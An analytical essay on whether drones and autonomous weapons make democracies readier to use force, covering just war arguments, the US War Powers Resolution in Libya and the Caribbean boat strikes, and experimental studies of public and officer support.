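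Premise 1 (that leaders weigh their own side's losses) applies more to some wars than to others, because casualty aversion varies. Research cited by Sauer and Schörnig finds that publics accept heavy losses when their country's survival is at stake, but far fewer in "wars of choice" such as humanitarian missions. Replacing soldiers with machines should therefore affect the decision to go to war most when the war is optional.

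Sauer and Schörnig doubt that premise 3 holds in the long run. Rivals copy the technology cheaply, which forces democracies to keep spending to stay ahead. A single Predator or Reaper can need as many as 170 people to fly it, repair it and process its images. An arms race could also lead to wars with many more casualties. But these burdens come later, so a leader who wants a quick, safe operation may ignore them. This is the same mistake as ordering the raids without expecting the bombings. It makes the argument more worrying, because the extra wars may not even benefit the country that starts them.

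Drones are only one way for a democracy to avoid losing soldiers. Sauer and Schörnig list two others, hiring private contractors and supporting local fighters from the air. Restricting machines would leave both available. The threshold for using force may also have fallen for unrelated reasons. When armed drones were barely in use, Conetta (2002), in *The "New Warfare" and the New American Calculus of War*, already saw American policy accepting a lower threshold, and gave the collapse of the Soviet Union as an important cause.

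Sauer and Schörnig also cite research finding that democracies spare enemy civilians only as long as they are winning with few losses of their own. If so, safer soldiers could make a country more willing to start wars but also more likely to spare civilians while fighting them.

### Moral hazard

Economists use the term moral hazard for the tendency to take more risk when someone else bears the loss, as when a driver with full insurance parks carelessly. John Kaag and Sarah Kreps applied it to drones in a New York Times essay, *The Moral Hazard of Drones* (2012). They retold Plato's story of Gyges, a shepherd who lived modestly until he found a ring that made him invisible. Once nobody could catch him, he seduced the queen and took the kingdom. Kaag and Kreps concluded that being able to kill people without losing troops doesn't mean a country should.

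The comparison with insurance is slightly off, because a president who sends infantry is in no more physical danger than one who sends machines. The political consequences of soldiers' deaths have restrained leaders, and machines weaken that restraint by keeping voters' relatives out of danger. People in the country under attack then bear nearly all the remaining risk, and they have no vote on the war. The attacking country's whole electorate can then be in the position of Kant's monarch, who could choose war without suffering from it.

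Kaag and Kreps also worried that pride in the accuracy of a drone strike could make officials careless about whether the person was a proper target at all, a concern highlighted in Foreign Policy In Focus' *As Drones Grown More Precise Their Targets Become Increasingly Vague*. A drone can hit a chosen person very accurately, but officials describe the people they may choose with loose terms such as "terrorist" and "contingent threat". Such carelessness would reduce restraint within a conflict, whether or not conflicts became more frequent.

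Other critics thought this was already happening. Peter Rudolf wrote in *Killing by Drones* that drones appeared to have lowered the threshold for American strikes and widened the range of people attacked. He doubted that the United States would have sent teams to Yemen to arrest or kill the same people. Daniel Brunstetter, a political scientist quoted in UCI School of Social Sciences' *The moral case for drones* (2012), feared that drones were becoming "a default strategy to be used almost anywhere", although the just war tradition allows war only as a last resort. The Air Force historian Daniel Haulman wrote "More willing to lose is more willing to use" in Providence's *Moral Hazard* (2016).

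These judgements concern one country's campaign and depend on what would have happened without drones. In some cases the country probably would not have acted, as Rudolf believed of Yemen. In others it might have launched a raid or bombed from crewed aircraft instead, in which case the drone changed the method but not the decision to use force.

### Persuading an unwilling public

In *How Just Could a Robot War Be?* (2008), the philosopher Peter Asaro feared that robots would "make it easier for leaders to take an unwilling nation into war". A democratic leader who wants a war has to persuade the public that it is worth fighting, and the public judges that largely by how many of its own soldiers are likely to die. Asaro thought governments had learned to deal with this by choosing safer ways of fighting and investing in technology that made them safer still.

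He is therefore concerned more with how easily the public can stop leaders than with what leaders want. A government has to make its case before enough people will accept a war in which soldiers are going to die, but many voters may not pay attention if none are.

Asaro concluded that just war theory makes robot soldiers "neither completely morally acceptable nor completely morally unacceptable", according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. Peter Mario Asaro*. In a later interview, *Military Robots and Just War Theory* (2010), he said part of the difficulty is that the theory can hardly ever rule out a weapon that both sides are willing to use against each other. He still favoured a treaty banning autonomous lethal weapons, because states can agree to give up a weapon whether or not it is unjust in principle.

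In the interview he used the CIA's drone campaign in Pakistan as an example. Without drones, he said, the United States would have had to get Pakistan's open consent, extend the Afghan war across the border, openly violate Pakistan's sovereignty, or risk losing pilots and commandos. Drones let it avoid that choice, and both governments could tolerate the campaign because neither had to defend it as a war.

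Asaro's evidence on conduct in war is more mixed. He noted that commando raids and conventional air strikes had killed far more civilians in Afghanistan than drones had. He attributed this partly to drones flying fewer missions and carrying smaller weapons, and partly to soldiers' fear. Afghan householders who hear shooting tend to come out armed, and commandos shoot them because they fear for their own lives. A machine has no life to protect. Even so, Asaro expected remote and automated warfare to shift risk from soldiers to civilians overall, partly because distance makes killing feel less serious.

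### Whether riskless killing is still war

Paul Kahn, a legal scholar, raised a different problem in *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare* (2002). He asked what gives soldiers the right to kill each other. Kahn answered that each side puts the other in danger, so each may defend itself. Guilt can't be the reason, because enemy soldiers may be conscripts who have done nothing wrong. Library of Social Science's *War Between Corporate Subjects* (2015) likewise says that "the willingness to die" creates "the license to kill".

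If one side faces no danger, this justification fails. Kahn concluded that such a conflict has to become policing. Police officers may not shoot people merely for belonging to the wrong group, and institutions control when they use force. He also expected weaker opponents to look for victims they could reach. Sauer and Schörnig quote his claim that Western military superiority creates "the conditions for increasing use of terrorism", and the militants in the example responded with terrorism.

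Kahn's argument has awkward consequences for ordinary war. Artillery crews and submarine commanders also try to attack from where the enemy can't hit back, and few people would say they lose the right to fire when they succeed. A drone crew may also be defending others, such as infantry under attack. Kahn's argument is more convincing when nobody on the attacking side is near the target. Asaro asked whether an enemy soldier who threatens only a robot poses enough of a threat to justify killing him. On Kahn's view, it is hard to see why he would.

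Kahn's point about institutions is useful even to someone who rejects his theory of killing. If danger to soldiers used to make leaders hesitate, and machines remove that danger, a country could adopt another restraint, such as a stricter rule about who must approve an attack.

### The duty not to waste soldiers' lives

Bradley Strawser, a philosopher who taught at the US Naval Postgraduate School, started instead from the duty to protect one's own soldiers in *Moral Predators* (2010). His principle of unnecessary risk says that, other things being equal, anyone who orders another person to achieve a good goal must not expose that person to lethal danger unless the danger helps achieve the goal in a way that safer means cannot. On this principle, if a drone can do the job as well as a crewed aircraft, the commander has a duty to send the drone. Strawser called drones "an extension of a long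 historical trajectory" of moving warriors away from their enemies, in a line quoted in 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2014).

He attached conditions, saying in a newspaper article quoted in First Things' *Drone Use Is (or at least can be) Moral* that drones could be the better weapon if they discriminated better than less precise weapons that put their operators at greater risk. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) extends the duty to autonomous weapons, arguing that a state should use a machine once it obeys the laws of war as well as the average drone with a human operator, because doing so also spares young operators psychological harm and guilt. Whether a machine can meet that standard is a separate dispute.

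Strawser's principle undermines the step from the prediction to a policy but does not dispute the first three premises. A government that kept its soldiers in danger to make itself more cautious would be risking their lives to restrain itself, and few critics defend that. Sauer and Schörnig accept that states must give their troops the best protection available. David Cortright, in Cato Unbound's *Reply to Wittes and Singh* (2012), denied objecting to keeping forces safe. His concern was that drones might weaken the moral and political constraints on using force.

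But the principle applies only once somebody has picked a good goal, and the argument about thresholds concerns how leaders pick goals. In the example, Strawser's principle correctly requires the leader to send machines against the invaders, but it doesn't settle whether the island was worth seizing. The principle also has an exception for means that would make the world worse. If fleets of machines did lead to many unjust wars, that exception might count against building them, even though a commander who already had them should still use them. So someone can consistently accept Strawser's duty and want stricter control over decisions to go to war.

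### Other deterrents and other weapons

Nathan Wood, a philosopher at Ghent University, attacked almost every part of the argument in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Force Short of War* (2022). Drawing on work by Maciej Zając, Wood first claimed that the prospect of deaths among its own soldiers is rarely what keeps a state from going to war. The United States could bomb the Bahamas, Barbados or Grenada into surrender at almost no risk, and probably Jamaica, Haiti or the Dominican Republic too, but the economic, political and moral consequences are enough to deter it.

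This objection challenges premise 1, and the harmless neighbour in the table is an example of it. The list of islands is poorly chosen, since American troops invaded the Dominican Republic in 1965 and Grenada in 1983. Even if other deterrents prevent some wars, they may not prevent all the wars that the prospect of soldiers' deaths now prevents. The argument is about close decisions over whether to go to war, unlike the decision whether to invade the Bahamas.

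Wood then considered aggressive states that ignore sanctions and condemnation. He replied that such states usually ignore their own losses too, citing Russia's conduct in Ukraine. That seems right about continuing a war, but the decision to start one depends on the losses that leaders expect. Wood himself cites accounts in which Russia invaded partly because it believed the Ukrainian government would fall "with just a little push". If so, the invasion is poor evidence that Russia would ignore the losses it expected.

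Wood next grants the first four steps but replies that the same reasoning would condemn artillery, aircraft and armoured vehicles, since any military advantage makes winning easier. It would also condemn body armour and field hospitals because they reduce deaths, yet nobody wants to abolish field hospitals to make politicians more careful. Wood credits this comparison to Strawser.

The reply works well against a ban whose only justification is that machines save soldiers' lives. It is weaker against the prediction that safer soldiers make war easier, since artillery and field medicine may have made some wars easier to start. Armour and medicine reduce deaths among soldiers, but a leader must still send them and explain why. A remotely operated force can bring the expected number of deaths among them close to zero, and the public may treat a war with no such deaths very differently from a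 war with few. Michael Walzer, whose account of just war Asaro used, shows how hard it is to dismiss that difference. He was left "uneasy" by the old argument for targeted killing when drones were used, though he thought it still made sense.

### Rescues and threats

Wood's most powerful example challenges premise 5, that the extra wars will mostly be bad ones. In Rwanda in 1994, killers with very simple weapons murdered between 500,000 and 800,000 people in about 100 days. Bill Clinton later said that outside action could have saved perhaps 300,000 of the victims. Wood blames the failure to act on the deaths of nineteen American servicemen in Somalia a year earlier, which had destroyed the willingness to undertake such missions. If machines had made a rescue politically possible, making force easier to use would have been a very good thing. Sauer and Schörnig acknowledged this possibility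 in a footnote, though they thought cheap and safe war would make democracies more aggressive in general.

The Rwanda example does show that some extra wars could be just. It also supports the argument that safer soldiers make war easier, because if nineteen deaths could stop a rescue on that scale, leaders must weigh their own losses very heavily. This is hard to reconcile with Wood's use of the Caribbean to show that casualty aversion prevents little.

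He also says that the additional wars would be almost exclusively humanitarian, but he gives no good reason for this. In the table, the same cut in costs that makes the leader stop the massacre also makes the leader seize the island. A rescue may also be harder to automate than an attack, because it involves guarding roads, feeding refugees and telling killers from the people fleeing them.

Wood mainly proposes that states could send autonomous weapons to a country under attack instead of sending troops. NATO armed Ukraine but did not fight beside it, because a clash between its forces and Russia's could have escalated disastrously. Autonomous weapons would let outside states do nearly as much as an army could, with fewer operators and without joining the war. In this case the weapons replace a larger use of force, so the conclusion in step 4 could be wrong even if the threshold falls. But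 an aggressor's allies could also send it autonomous weapons, and in the case of Pakistan, Asaro objected to this same ability to intervene without going to war.

The last reply is about deterrence, and Johnson's remark about Taiwan was an early version of it. With soldiers, the leader in the example would lose 30 points by stopping a massacre and gain 25, so the regime can safely ignore any threat to intervene. With machines, the leader would lose only 14 points, so the threat becomes believable. If the regime backs down, the leader's threshold for using force has fallen, but nobody has used force.

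A believable threat can also serve bad purposes. If the island's owner has no machines of its own, it may hand over the island because it now expects to lose it anyway. No war would be counted, but the leader would have gained by intimidation something that was previously out of reach. A threat to send machines may also be less convincing than a threat to send soldiers. Sending soldiers shows that a government is prepared to lose people and will probably not give up quickly. Sending only machines shows much less commitment, so an opponent may destroy them and see whether soldiers follow.

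## War without own casualties and the US War Powers Resolution: Libya in 2011 and the boat strikes of 2025

In the United States, danger to its own soldiers matters legally as well as politically. A 1973 law limits how long a president may fight without congressional approval. One Democratic and one Republican administration have argued that the limit did not apply to them, partly or mainly because American forces were in little danger.

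### What the law requires of a president

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war and makes the president commander-in-chief, but it leaves unclear who decides on fighting short of a declared war. Congress tried to settle this in the *War Powers Resolution*, which it passed over President Nixon's veto as the Vietnam War was ending and has never amended.

The president must consult Congress "in every possible instance" before sending forces into hostilities. Within 48 hours of sending them, the president must also report to the leaders of both chambers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Understanding the War Powers Resolution*. The president must end the operation within 60 days of that report unless Congress has approved it. The president may take up to 30 more days, but only after certifying in writing that the troops need the time to withdraw safely.

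Congress can also order the forces home at any time by a concurrent resolution, which both chambers pass without sending it to the president. Since the Supreme Court struck down a similar device in *INS v. Chadha* in 1983, lawyers have widely doubted that such an order is binding. A joint resolution would be binding, but the president can veto it, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. The 60-day limit is therefore unusually valuable to Congress, because it is supposed to stop a war even if Congress does nothing.

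The time limit was meant to restrain presidents, but it depends on the word "hostilities", which the law does not define and largely leaves to them to interpret. A president who decides that an operation is not "hostilities" has no deadline. Presidents must also report some deployments of combat-equipped troops, but those reports do not trigger the limit. Senator Jacob Javits, one of the law's main sponsors, conceded in 1973 that the word was vague and said that "that decision would be for the President to make".

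### Libya in 2011

On 19 March 2011 the United States and its allies began bombing Libya to stop Muammar Qaddafi's forces from attacking civilians. The UN Security Council had authorised the operation, but Congress had not. President Obama reported to Congress within 48 hours, and on 4 April American forces moved into a supporting role under NATO command. Congress had still not voted to authorise the operation by 20 May, the sixtieth day, but the United States continued to take part.

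Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, explained why to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on 28 June. In *Libya and War Powers*, Koh (2011) did not argue that the 60-day limit was unconstitutional, so he had to show that the fighting in Libya did not amount to "hostilities". Chesney (2011), in *Koh on the Constitutionality of WPR 60-Day Clock*, pointed out that Koh's later written answers endorsed a 1980 Justice Department opinion that accepted the limit.

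Koh started from a 1975 letter in which lawyers for the State and Defense Departments told Congress that they took "hostilities" to mean that American units were "actively engaged in exchanges of fire with opposing units of hostile forces". They suggested that the word need not cover operations in which the mission, the exposure of American forces and the risk of escalation were all limited. Koh added a fourth consideration, limited military means, and argued that the Libya operation was limited in all four respects.

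The mission was limited because the United States was supporting a NATO operation with a UN mandate to protect civilians. Exposure was limited because there had been no American casualties, and US forces faced no serious threat and were not exchanging fire with Libyan forces. The risk of escalation was low because the United States had no ground troops in Libya. The means were limited because allied aircraft flew the overwhelming majority of strike missions, while the United States mostly supplied intelligence and refuelling. Its own attacks consisted of strikes on air defences and "limited strikes by Predator unmanned aerial vehicles". In Kosovo in 1999, by contrast, the United States had provided two-thirds of the aircraft and dropped or fired more than 23,000 weapons.

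Koh said that he might have reached a different conclusion if any of the four had been missing. But he also argued that the Congress of 1973 was "principally concerned with the safety of U.S. forces" and with the danger of getting stuck in a war. He found support in the law's wording, which starts the clock with the "introduction" of American forces "into hostilities".

He cited earlier presidents who had read "hostilities" even more narrowly. The Reagan administration denied that its marines in Lebanon were in hostilities, although attacks had killed four of them and wounded several dozen. It did not acknowledge hostilities in Grenada either, where nearly twenty Americans died. These precedents show that the narrow reading was long-standing, but they are weak evidence that it was right, because it is hard to see what the 60-day limit is for if it does not cover the invasion of Grenada.

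The danger in Libya was low but not zero. An American F-15E crashed there on 21 March after a malfunction, and rescuers recovered both crew members. The Pentagon also gave danger pay to people who flew over Libya or served on ships within 110 nautical miles of its coast. Koh replied that the Pentagon gave similar pay in Greece and Montenegro, where nobody thought there were hostilities.

### The objections to Koh's argument

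The most awkward objection came from the law's drafting history. According to a 1973 House committee report, the drafters had replaced "armed conflict" with "hostilities" because they considered "hostilities" somewhat broader. Senator Richard Lugar therefore asked whether American forces were in an armed conflict in Libya. Koh (2011), in *Questions for the Record*, answered that they were, for the purposes of international law. If every armed conflict counts as hostilities, the forces were also in hostilities. Koh had already responded in his testimony that the House report gave no clear direction on what either term meant. In *Koh's Written Testimony on the WPR*, the law professor Robert Chesney (2011) was sympathetic to some of Koh's other arguments but thought he was struggling with this one.

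Louis Fisher, a specialist on the separation of powers, told the same hearing that the operation was both a war and hostilities. In Fisher (2011), *Libya and War Powers*, he objected that a country with superior weapons could pulverise another without any "hostilities", as long as it suffered hardly any casualties itself. Koh's test avoids the most extreme version of this because it also requires limited means. It does much less to prevent a long campaign of small strikes whose deaths add up.

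Lawyers inside the government disagreed with Koh too. The antiwar blog post *John Yoo is to Guantanamo What Harold Koh is to Libya* (2011) complained that Obama had preferred Koh's view to that of his top military and administration lawyers. Charlie Savage of The New York Times had identified two of them earlier that month as Jeh Johnson, the Pentagon's general counsel, and Caroline Krass, the acting head of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. That office normally decides what the law means for the executive branch. But Obama sided with Koh and the White House counsel, Robert Bauer.

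Congress was divided. On 24 June the House refused to authorise the operation by 295 votes to 123, then refused to restrict its funding by 238 to 180. Some leading members accepted the administration's reading, including Senator John Kerry, who argued that there were no hostilities because "no American is being shot at". NATO's operation continued until 31 October, more than five months after the deadline.

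Crewed aircraft did most of the bombing in Libya, and they were safe largely because Libya's air defences were weak and the alliance destroyed them early, so drones did not make the war possible. Koh's argument concerned the danger to Americans, regardless of the weapon used.

### The boat strikes

On 2 September 2025 an American strike killed 11 people on a boat in the Caribbean. The Trump administration said that a Venezuelan cartel operated the boat and that its crew were smuggling drugs. The strike was the first of a long series there and in the eastern Pacific. President Trump notified Congress on 4 September, so the War Powers Resolution's 60-day period ended on 3 November.

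T. Elliot Gaiser, head of the Office of Legal Counsel, told a small group of lawmakers a few days before the deadline that the strikes were not hostilities and could continue without a vote, according to Lyngaas in *Justice Department tells Congress Trump doesn’t need its approval for military strikes*. At the time, the president appeared to be considering attacks inside Venezuela, according to the Daily Herald's *Trump administration tells Congress war law doesn’t apply to cartel strikes*.

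In the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration argues Caribbean strikes do not meet requirements*, a senior official said that even at its broadest, the War Powers Resolution applied to "placing U.S. servicemembers in harm's way". The official argued that the strikes did not do this because drones launched from naval vessels carried out most of them, at distances too great for the boats' crews to endanger any Americans. Roll Call (2025) reported the same position from the White House on the day of the deadline.

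People chose these targets, the drones were remotely operated, and the administration's argument did not depend on autonomy. General Francis Donovan, who leads US Southern Command, told Congress in March 2026 that when the department picks targets, it considers what the people on a boat are doing and whether they belong to a designated terrorist organisation, according to the Lead Inspector General's *Operation Southern Spear* (2026). Southern Command also says Donovan directed individual strikes, as in its *Lethal Kinetic Strike, August 23, 2026* (2026).

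Common Dreams, a progressive news site, was among those who noticed the resemblance to Libya. But the administration's public explanation was much simpler than Koh's. It relied almost entirely on US forces' limited exposure to danger, and the boat strikes fit Koh's other conditions poorly.

| Koh's condition | Libya, 2011 | Boat strikes, from 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limited mission | Support for a NATO operation with a UN mandate | An American campaign with no UN mandate and no end date |
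| Limited exposure | No ground troops and no American casualties | American crews out of the boats' reach |
| Limited risk of escalation | Little chance of a larger American war | Tension with Venezuela, then an American raid on Caracas in January 2026 |
| Limited means | Allies flew most of the strikes | American forces carried out the strikes themselves |

The boat strikes show the same weakness in Koh's test. One could argue that the means are limited because each strike is small, even though the strikes have now gone on for more than a year.

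Two former State Department lawyers answered the administration in Just Security, a website on national security law. They argued that even a president with constitutional authority to use force must stop after 60 days without approval. POGO, a group that monitors the US government, pointed out that the administration contradicts itself when it justifies killing suspected smugglers by saying the country is in an armed conflict with the cartels, yet denies that the killing counts as hostilities. Lugar had exposed the same tension in Koh's position. It is more serious here, because this administration uses the claim of an armed conflict to justify killing people whom the Coast Guard would ordinarily detain.

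The administration's reading seems the weaker one, although it has some basis in the text. Drone operators on a distant ship or base have not obviously been introduced into hostilities. But Congress wanted a say in decisions to fight as well as protection for its troops, and a law that applied only when those troops were in danger would leave presidents free to attack anyone who could not shoot back.

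### What Congress did

Opponents tried four times in 2025 to stop the strikes or prevent a wider war with Venezuela.

| Date | Chamber | Proposal | For | Against |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 October | Senate | Stop the boat strikes | 48 | 51 |
| 6 November | Senate | End hostilities within or against Venezuela | 49 | 51 |
| 17 December | House | End hostilities with designated terrorist organisations in the region | 210 | 216 |
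| 17 December | House | Bar an attack on Venezuela | 211 | 213 |

Senators voted mostly along party lines. Rand Paul and Lisa Murkowski were the only Republicans to support the October proposal, and the Democrat John Fetterman opposed it (CBS News, *Senate votes down war powers resolution aimed at blocking Trump's strikes*). The two Republicans joined the Democrats again in November (Rapid City Post, *US Senate fails to pass war powers resolution blocking Trump attacks*, 2025). Adam Schiff, a Democratic sponsor, told CBS News that some colleagues had been more comfortable when they expected a very short campaign.

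The Congressional Record entry *Directing the President, Pursuant to Section 5(c) of the War Powers Resolution* contains the first House vote in December. Two Republicans supported the proposal and two Democrats opposed it, according to the San Juan Daily Star.

These margins show why the definition of "hostilities" matters. If the clock had applied, the strikes would have had to stop in November unless a majority in each chamber voted for them. Under the administration's reading, they could continue unless a majority in each chamber voted against them, and probably unless two-thirds did, because the president could veto the measure. Congress might well have approved the strikes if it had been forced to choose, since the president's party controlled both chambers.

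The strikes had killed at least 227 people by September 2026, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Ranking Members Meeks, Smith, Himes, and Thompson Introduce War Powers Resolution* (2026), which announced another attempt to end them. The military had paused the strikes in late June to help after earthquakes in Venezuela and to review its procedures. It resumed them in August under revised, secret targeting guidance, as StoptheDrugWar.org, a campaign group, reported in *US Kills Two More in Caribbean Boat Strike* (2026).

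A strike on 30 November killed six people, according to *US kills 6 in alleged drug boat strike as legal concerns persist* (Ceder, 2026). Another on 5 December killed two and brought the death toll to at least 248, according to *U.S. military destroys alleged drug boat in Caribbean Sea, killing 2 people* (CBS News, 2026). The Hill had counted at least 74 strikes by then, according to *US military strike kills 2 aboard alleged drug boat in Caribbean* (Inquisitr, 2026). Survivors of one strike and relatives of men killed in another have sued the administration.

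The strikes also bear on whether attackers show more restraint when they are safe. According to Inquisitr, The Hill reported that one strike in September 2025 killed survivors. Some Democrats called this a war crime, while Roger Wicker, the Republican who then chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, said he had seen no evidence of one. No American crew was close enough for the survivors to threaten it, so the attackers could have waited, but in this case their safety did not lead them to do so.

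Congress behaved differently over Iran. In June 2026 the Senate joined the House in voting to halt the war there (Zengerle 2026, *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war*). Iran's ability to hit back at American forces may have moved legislators to act, but the war was also far larger and more expensive than the boat strikes, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of that risk.

### Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia

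The United States had already spent years attacking people with drones outside its declared war zones. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a newsroom in London, tracked these campaigns until 2020 using press reports, official statements and its own investigations. Its figures for Yemen and Somalia include some attacks by crewed aircraft and missiles.

| Country | Minimum strikes | People killed | Civilians among them |
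| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pakistan | 430 | 2,515–4,026 | 424–969 |
| Yemen | 336 | 1,020–1,389 | 174–225 |
| Somalia | 202 | 1,197–1,410 | 12–97 |

The government's figures for civilians are much lower. In July 2016 the Director of National Intelligence reported that 473 strikes outside areas of active hostilities from 2009 to 2015 had killed 64 to 116 non-combatants. The Bureau estimated 380 to 801 for the same period. Some of the gap probably comes from disagreement about who counted as a fighter, and reporters often could not reach the strike sites.

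The drones' pilots were in almost no danger because the enemy could not reach them, but Americans who helped them find targets were at risk. In December 2009 a suicide bomber killed seven people working for the CIA at a base in Khost, Afghanistan, that supported the drone campaign in Pakistan.

These campaigns are less useful as evidence about the War Powers Resolution. The CIA ran the strikes in Pakistan, and the resolution covers only the armed forces. For military strikes, presidents relied on the authorisation Congress passed after the 11 September 2001 attacks. The campaigns are more useful for finding out whether drones led to more attacks.

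### Would the attacks have happened anyway?

The number of drone strikes doesn't show how many extra attacks drones caused, because a drone strike may have replaced another kind of attack. Suppose a government carries out 100 drone strikes. If it would otherwise have sent bombers or commandos on 70 of those occasions, drones caused 30 extra attacks and made the other 70 safer for its own forces. If it would have sent them on only five, drones caused 95 extra attacks.

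Drones replaced some other kinds of attack in Somalia. American forces used gunships there in 2007 and cruise missiles in 2008, and in September 2009 commandos in helicopters killed Saleh Ali Saleh Nabhan, a senior member of al-Qaeda. The first reported drone strike there came in 2011.

In Yemen, drones partly replaced cruise missiles, which were just as safe for the attacker but could not circle and watch the target first. In December 2009, American cruise missiles hit the village of al-Majala and killed 41 civilians, according to a Yemeni parliamentary inquiry. Replacing cruise missiles with drones may have saved civilians without changing the risk to Americans.

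The argument that drones led to more use of force is strongest for Pakistan. American commandos raided a village there in September 2008, and Pakistan protested so strongly that the United States did not openly send troops in again until the raid that killed Osama bin Laden in 2011. Without drones, the United States is very unlikely to have carried out hundreds of such raids. But pilot safety was only one attraction of drones, which, as Asaro observed, also let both governments avoid admitting what was happening.

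The Bureau counted 128 strikes in Pakistan in 2010 and three in 2016, though drone pilots were no less safe in 2016. Relations with Pakistan, the rules for choosing targets and the war in neighbouring Afghanistan had all changed, and a government that can attack safely may still decide not to. This is consistent with the argument about thresholds, which is only that safety removes one reason to hold back.

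The obvious alternative to striking the boats was arresting their crews. From April to June 2026 the military struck at least 19 boats and killed an estimated 56 people. In the same three months the Coast Guard stopped 25 drug shipments and detained 45 suspects, according to the Lead Inspector General. The Coast Guard said it had not changed its operations, though it averaged about two cutters a day in the area, compared with five in August and September 2025. Some strikes may therefore have replaced arrests, and others may have hit boats that nobody would have stopped. In both cases the campaign added lethal force. Drones may not have been necessary, since crewed aircraft could also have attacked small boats at little risk.

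The same administration was also willing to put its own soldiers in danger. On 3 January 2026 American forces flew into Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. It might therefore have attacked the boats even without drones, although leaders may accept risks to capture a president that they would not accept for a routine strike on smugglers.

Libya and the boat strikes show that two administrations used the safety of their own forces as a legal reason to continue without a vote in Congress. They do not show how a president would have acted without drones. So far this argument has covered attacks from the air and sea, because a ground operation puts soldiers within reach of the enemy. A president who could invade with only machines might make the same argument.

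## Experiments on casualties, public support and escalation

Researchers cannot rerun the campaign in Pakistan without drones, so they use experiments instead. They invent a crisis, randomly divide people into groups, and tell only some of the groups that the weapon has a crew. Since 2015 they have done this with members of the public, military officers and small teams of planners.

Their results concern three outcomes that people often confuse: whether a country starts to use force, how strongly it retaliates after a loss, and whether fighting escalates unintentionally. Reducing the risk to soldiers could affect each one differently. Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT and former Air Force officer, argues in *The Remote Revolution* (2025) that drones encourage leaders to use force, but that drone operations are less likely to escalate into larger conflicts than similar operations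 with crewed aircraft. In *Bringing Democratic Accountability To Remote Weapons*, Schleusener quotes Lin-Greenberg's phrase for the result, "more but milder conflicts". The experiments support some parts of that claim much better than others.

### Public support for drone strikes

Americans generally approve more of sending drones than of sending troops, but the soldiers' safety may not be the main reason.

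For their study *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2015), James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke recruited more than 3,000 Americans in early 2015 through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online market for small jobs. Each participant read one of 12 mock news stories about a planned US attack in Yemen and rated their approval on a four-point scale. The stories differed in whether the attack used drones, crewed aircraft or ground troops, and in whether its goal was to hit terrorists, stop mass killings, protect oil shipments or save a government from violent overthrow. About 300 people read each story.

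Readers expected the fewest American casualties from drones and the most from ground troops, so they understood the difference in risk. They preferred drones to ground troops whatever the goal, and preferred drones to crewed aircraft for every goal except stopping mass killings. That exception counts somewhat against Wood's hope that machines would make rescues politically possible, although readers still preferred drones to ground troops for that goal.

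The differences were small. Changing the weapon moved the average answer from just below "somewhat approve" part of the way towards "somewhat disapprove", a shift roughly as large as the gap between men and women. Walsh and Schulzke concluded that drones could change which side has the majority in a closely divided country but would not make an unpopular war popular. The differences were small even though the drone versions of their stories stated outright that no American personnel would be at risk.

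Lin-Greenberg found a clearer effect in his dissertation, *Remote Controlled Restraint* (2019), but only on his second attempt. He described a plan to destroy a rival's chemical weapons plant. Among 303 members of the public, 61 percent would have launched it with ground troops, 52 percent with a crewed bomber and 57 percent with drones, but these differences could be due to chance. He then asked 1,609 other people whether they approved of the government's plan, which is closer to what voters actually do. He also varied the plan's chance of success.

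| Force sent | Approve if success is unlikely | Approve if success is likely |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ground troops | 15.6% | 53.0% |
| Crewed aircraft | 20.3% | 61.3% |
| Drones | 40.1% | 77.1% |

Using drones instead of ground troops raised approval by about 24 percentage points, whether or not the plan was likely to work. A good chance of success raised approval by about 37 points for both drones and ground troops. More people approved of using ground troops who would probably succeed than drones that would probably fail.

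Later experiments cast doubt on whether soldiers' safety alone explains these gaps in support. People who learn that the government has chosen drones may also infer something about the conflict, for example that the enemy is especially dangerous to ground troops, so the groups may be judging different wars. *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force* (McDonald and Walsh, 2020) reports three survey experiments that removed this clue by leading participants to believe that the weather had decided between drones and ground troops. Support no longer differed, even though drones would still have kept soldiers safe.

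Soldiers' safety probably still has some effect on public support. When Lin-Greenberg asked people to explain their answers, 34 percent of those who had read about a promising drone mission mentioned the low risk to American forces, compared with under 2 percent of those who had read about ground troops. But people do not always explain their own opinions well. In surveys of 5,485 people in Italy, Poland and Germany, respondents also preferred drone strikes to traditional operations, but telling them about the reduced danger to soldiers made no significant difference.

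All these drones had remote pilots. Walsh and Schulzke expected autonomy to add little public support, since it would not make those pilots safer. In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016), the political scientist Michael Horowitz found that Americans were more willing to use autonomous weapons when told that doing so would protect American troops, and more willing to develop them when other countries might do so first. Objections to autonomous weapons therefore seem to weaken when a government would be most tempted to use them.

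Public opinion is indirect evidence for premise 1 of the argument about thresholds, that leaders weigh their own side's losses. It matters only if leaders respond to it, and a president can act first and win approval later.

### What officers and presidents choose

Military officers reacted to the choice of weapon far more strongly than the public did. In October 2018 Lin-Greenberg gave the chemical weapons scenario to 78 officers at two US Air Force colleges. He asked them to imagine that they were planners at a regional command and told them that there was a 50 percent chance the enemy would attack the force they sent and a moderate chance the mission would succeed. Two of the 25 officers assigned ground troops would have advised launching the mission, as would eight of the 26 assigned a crewed bomber and 17 of the 27 assigned drones.

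The groups were small, so the true share for drones could plausibly be anywhere from 43 to 80 percent, but even 43 percent is well above the 8 percent for ground troops. Because the officers could refuse the mission, this is the most direct experimental evidence that reducing the risk to soldiers lowers the threshold for using force. More than a third of the officers with drones still refused, often because the strike might fail and provoke the chemical attack it was meant to prevent.

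Lin-Greenberg also ran a wargame, an exercise in which players work through an invented conflict. Seven teams had to plan a reconnaissance flight along a tense border, using a crewed MC-12 aircraft, a Predator drone or both. Six teams sent only the drone. The seventh planned to use both, after a Special Forces veteran argued that pilots notice things a camera misses. The game shows that planners will replace a crewed aircraft with a drone if they can, the kind of substitution that made the real campaigns hard to interpret. It does not show that drones cause more missions, because every team had to fly something.

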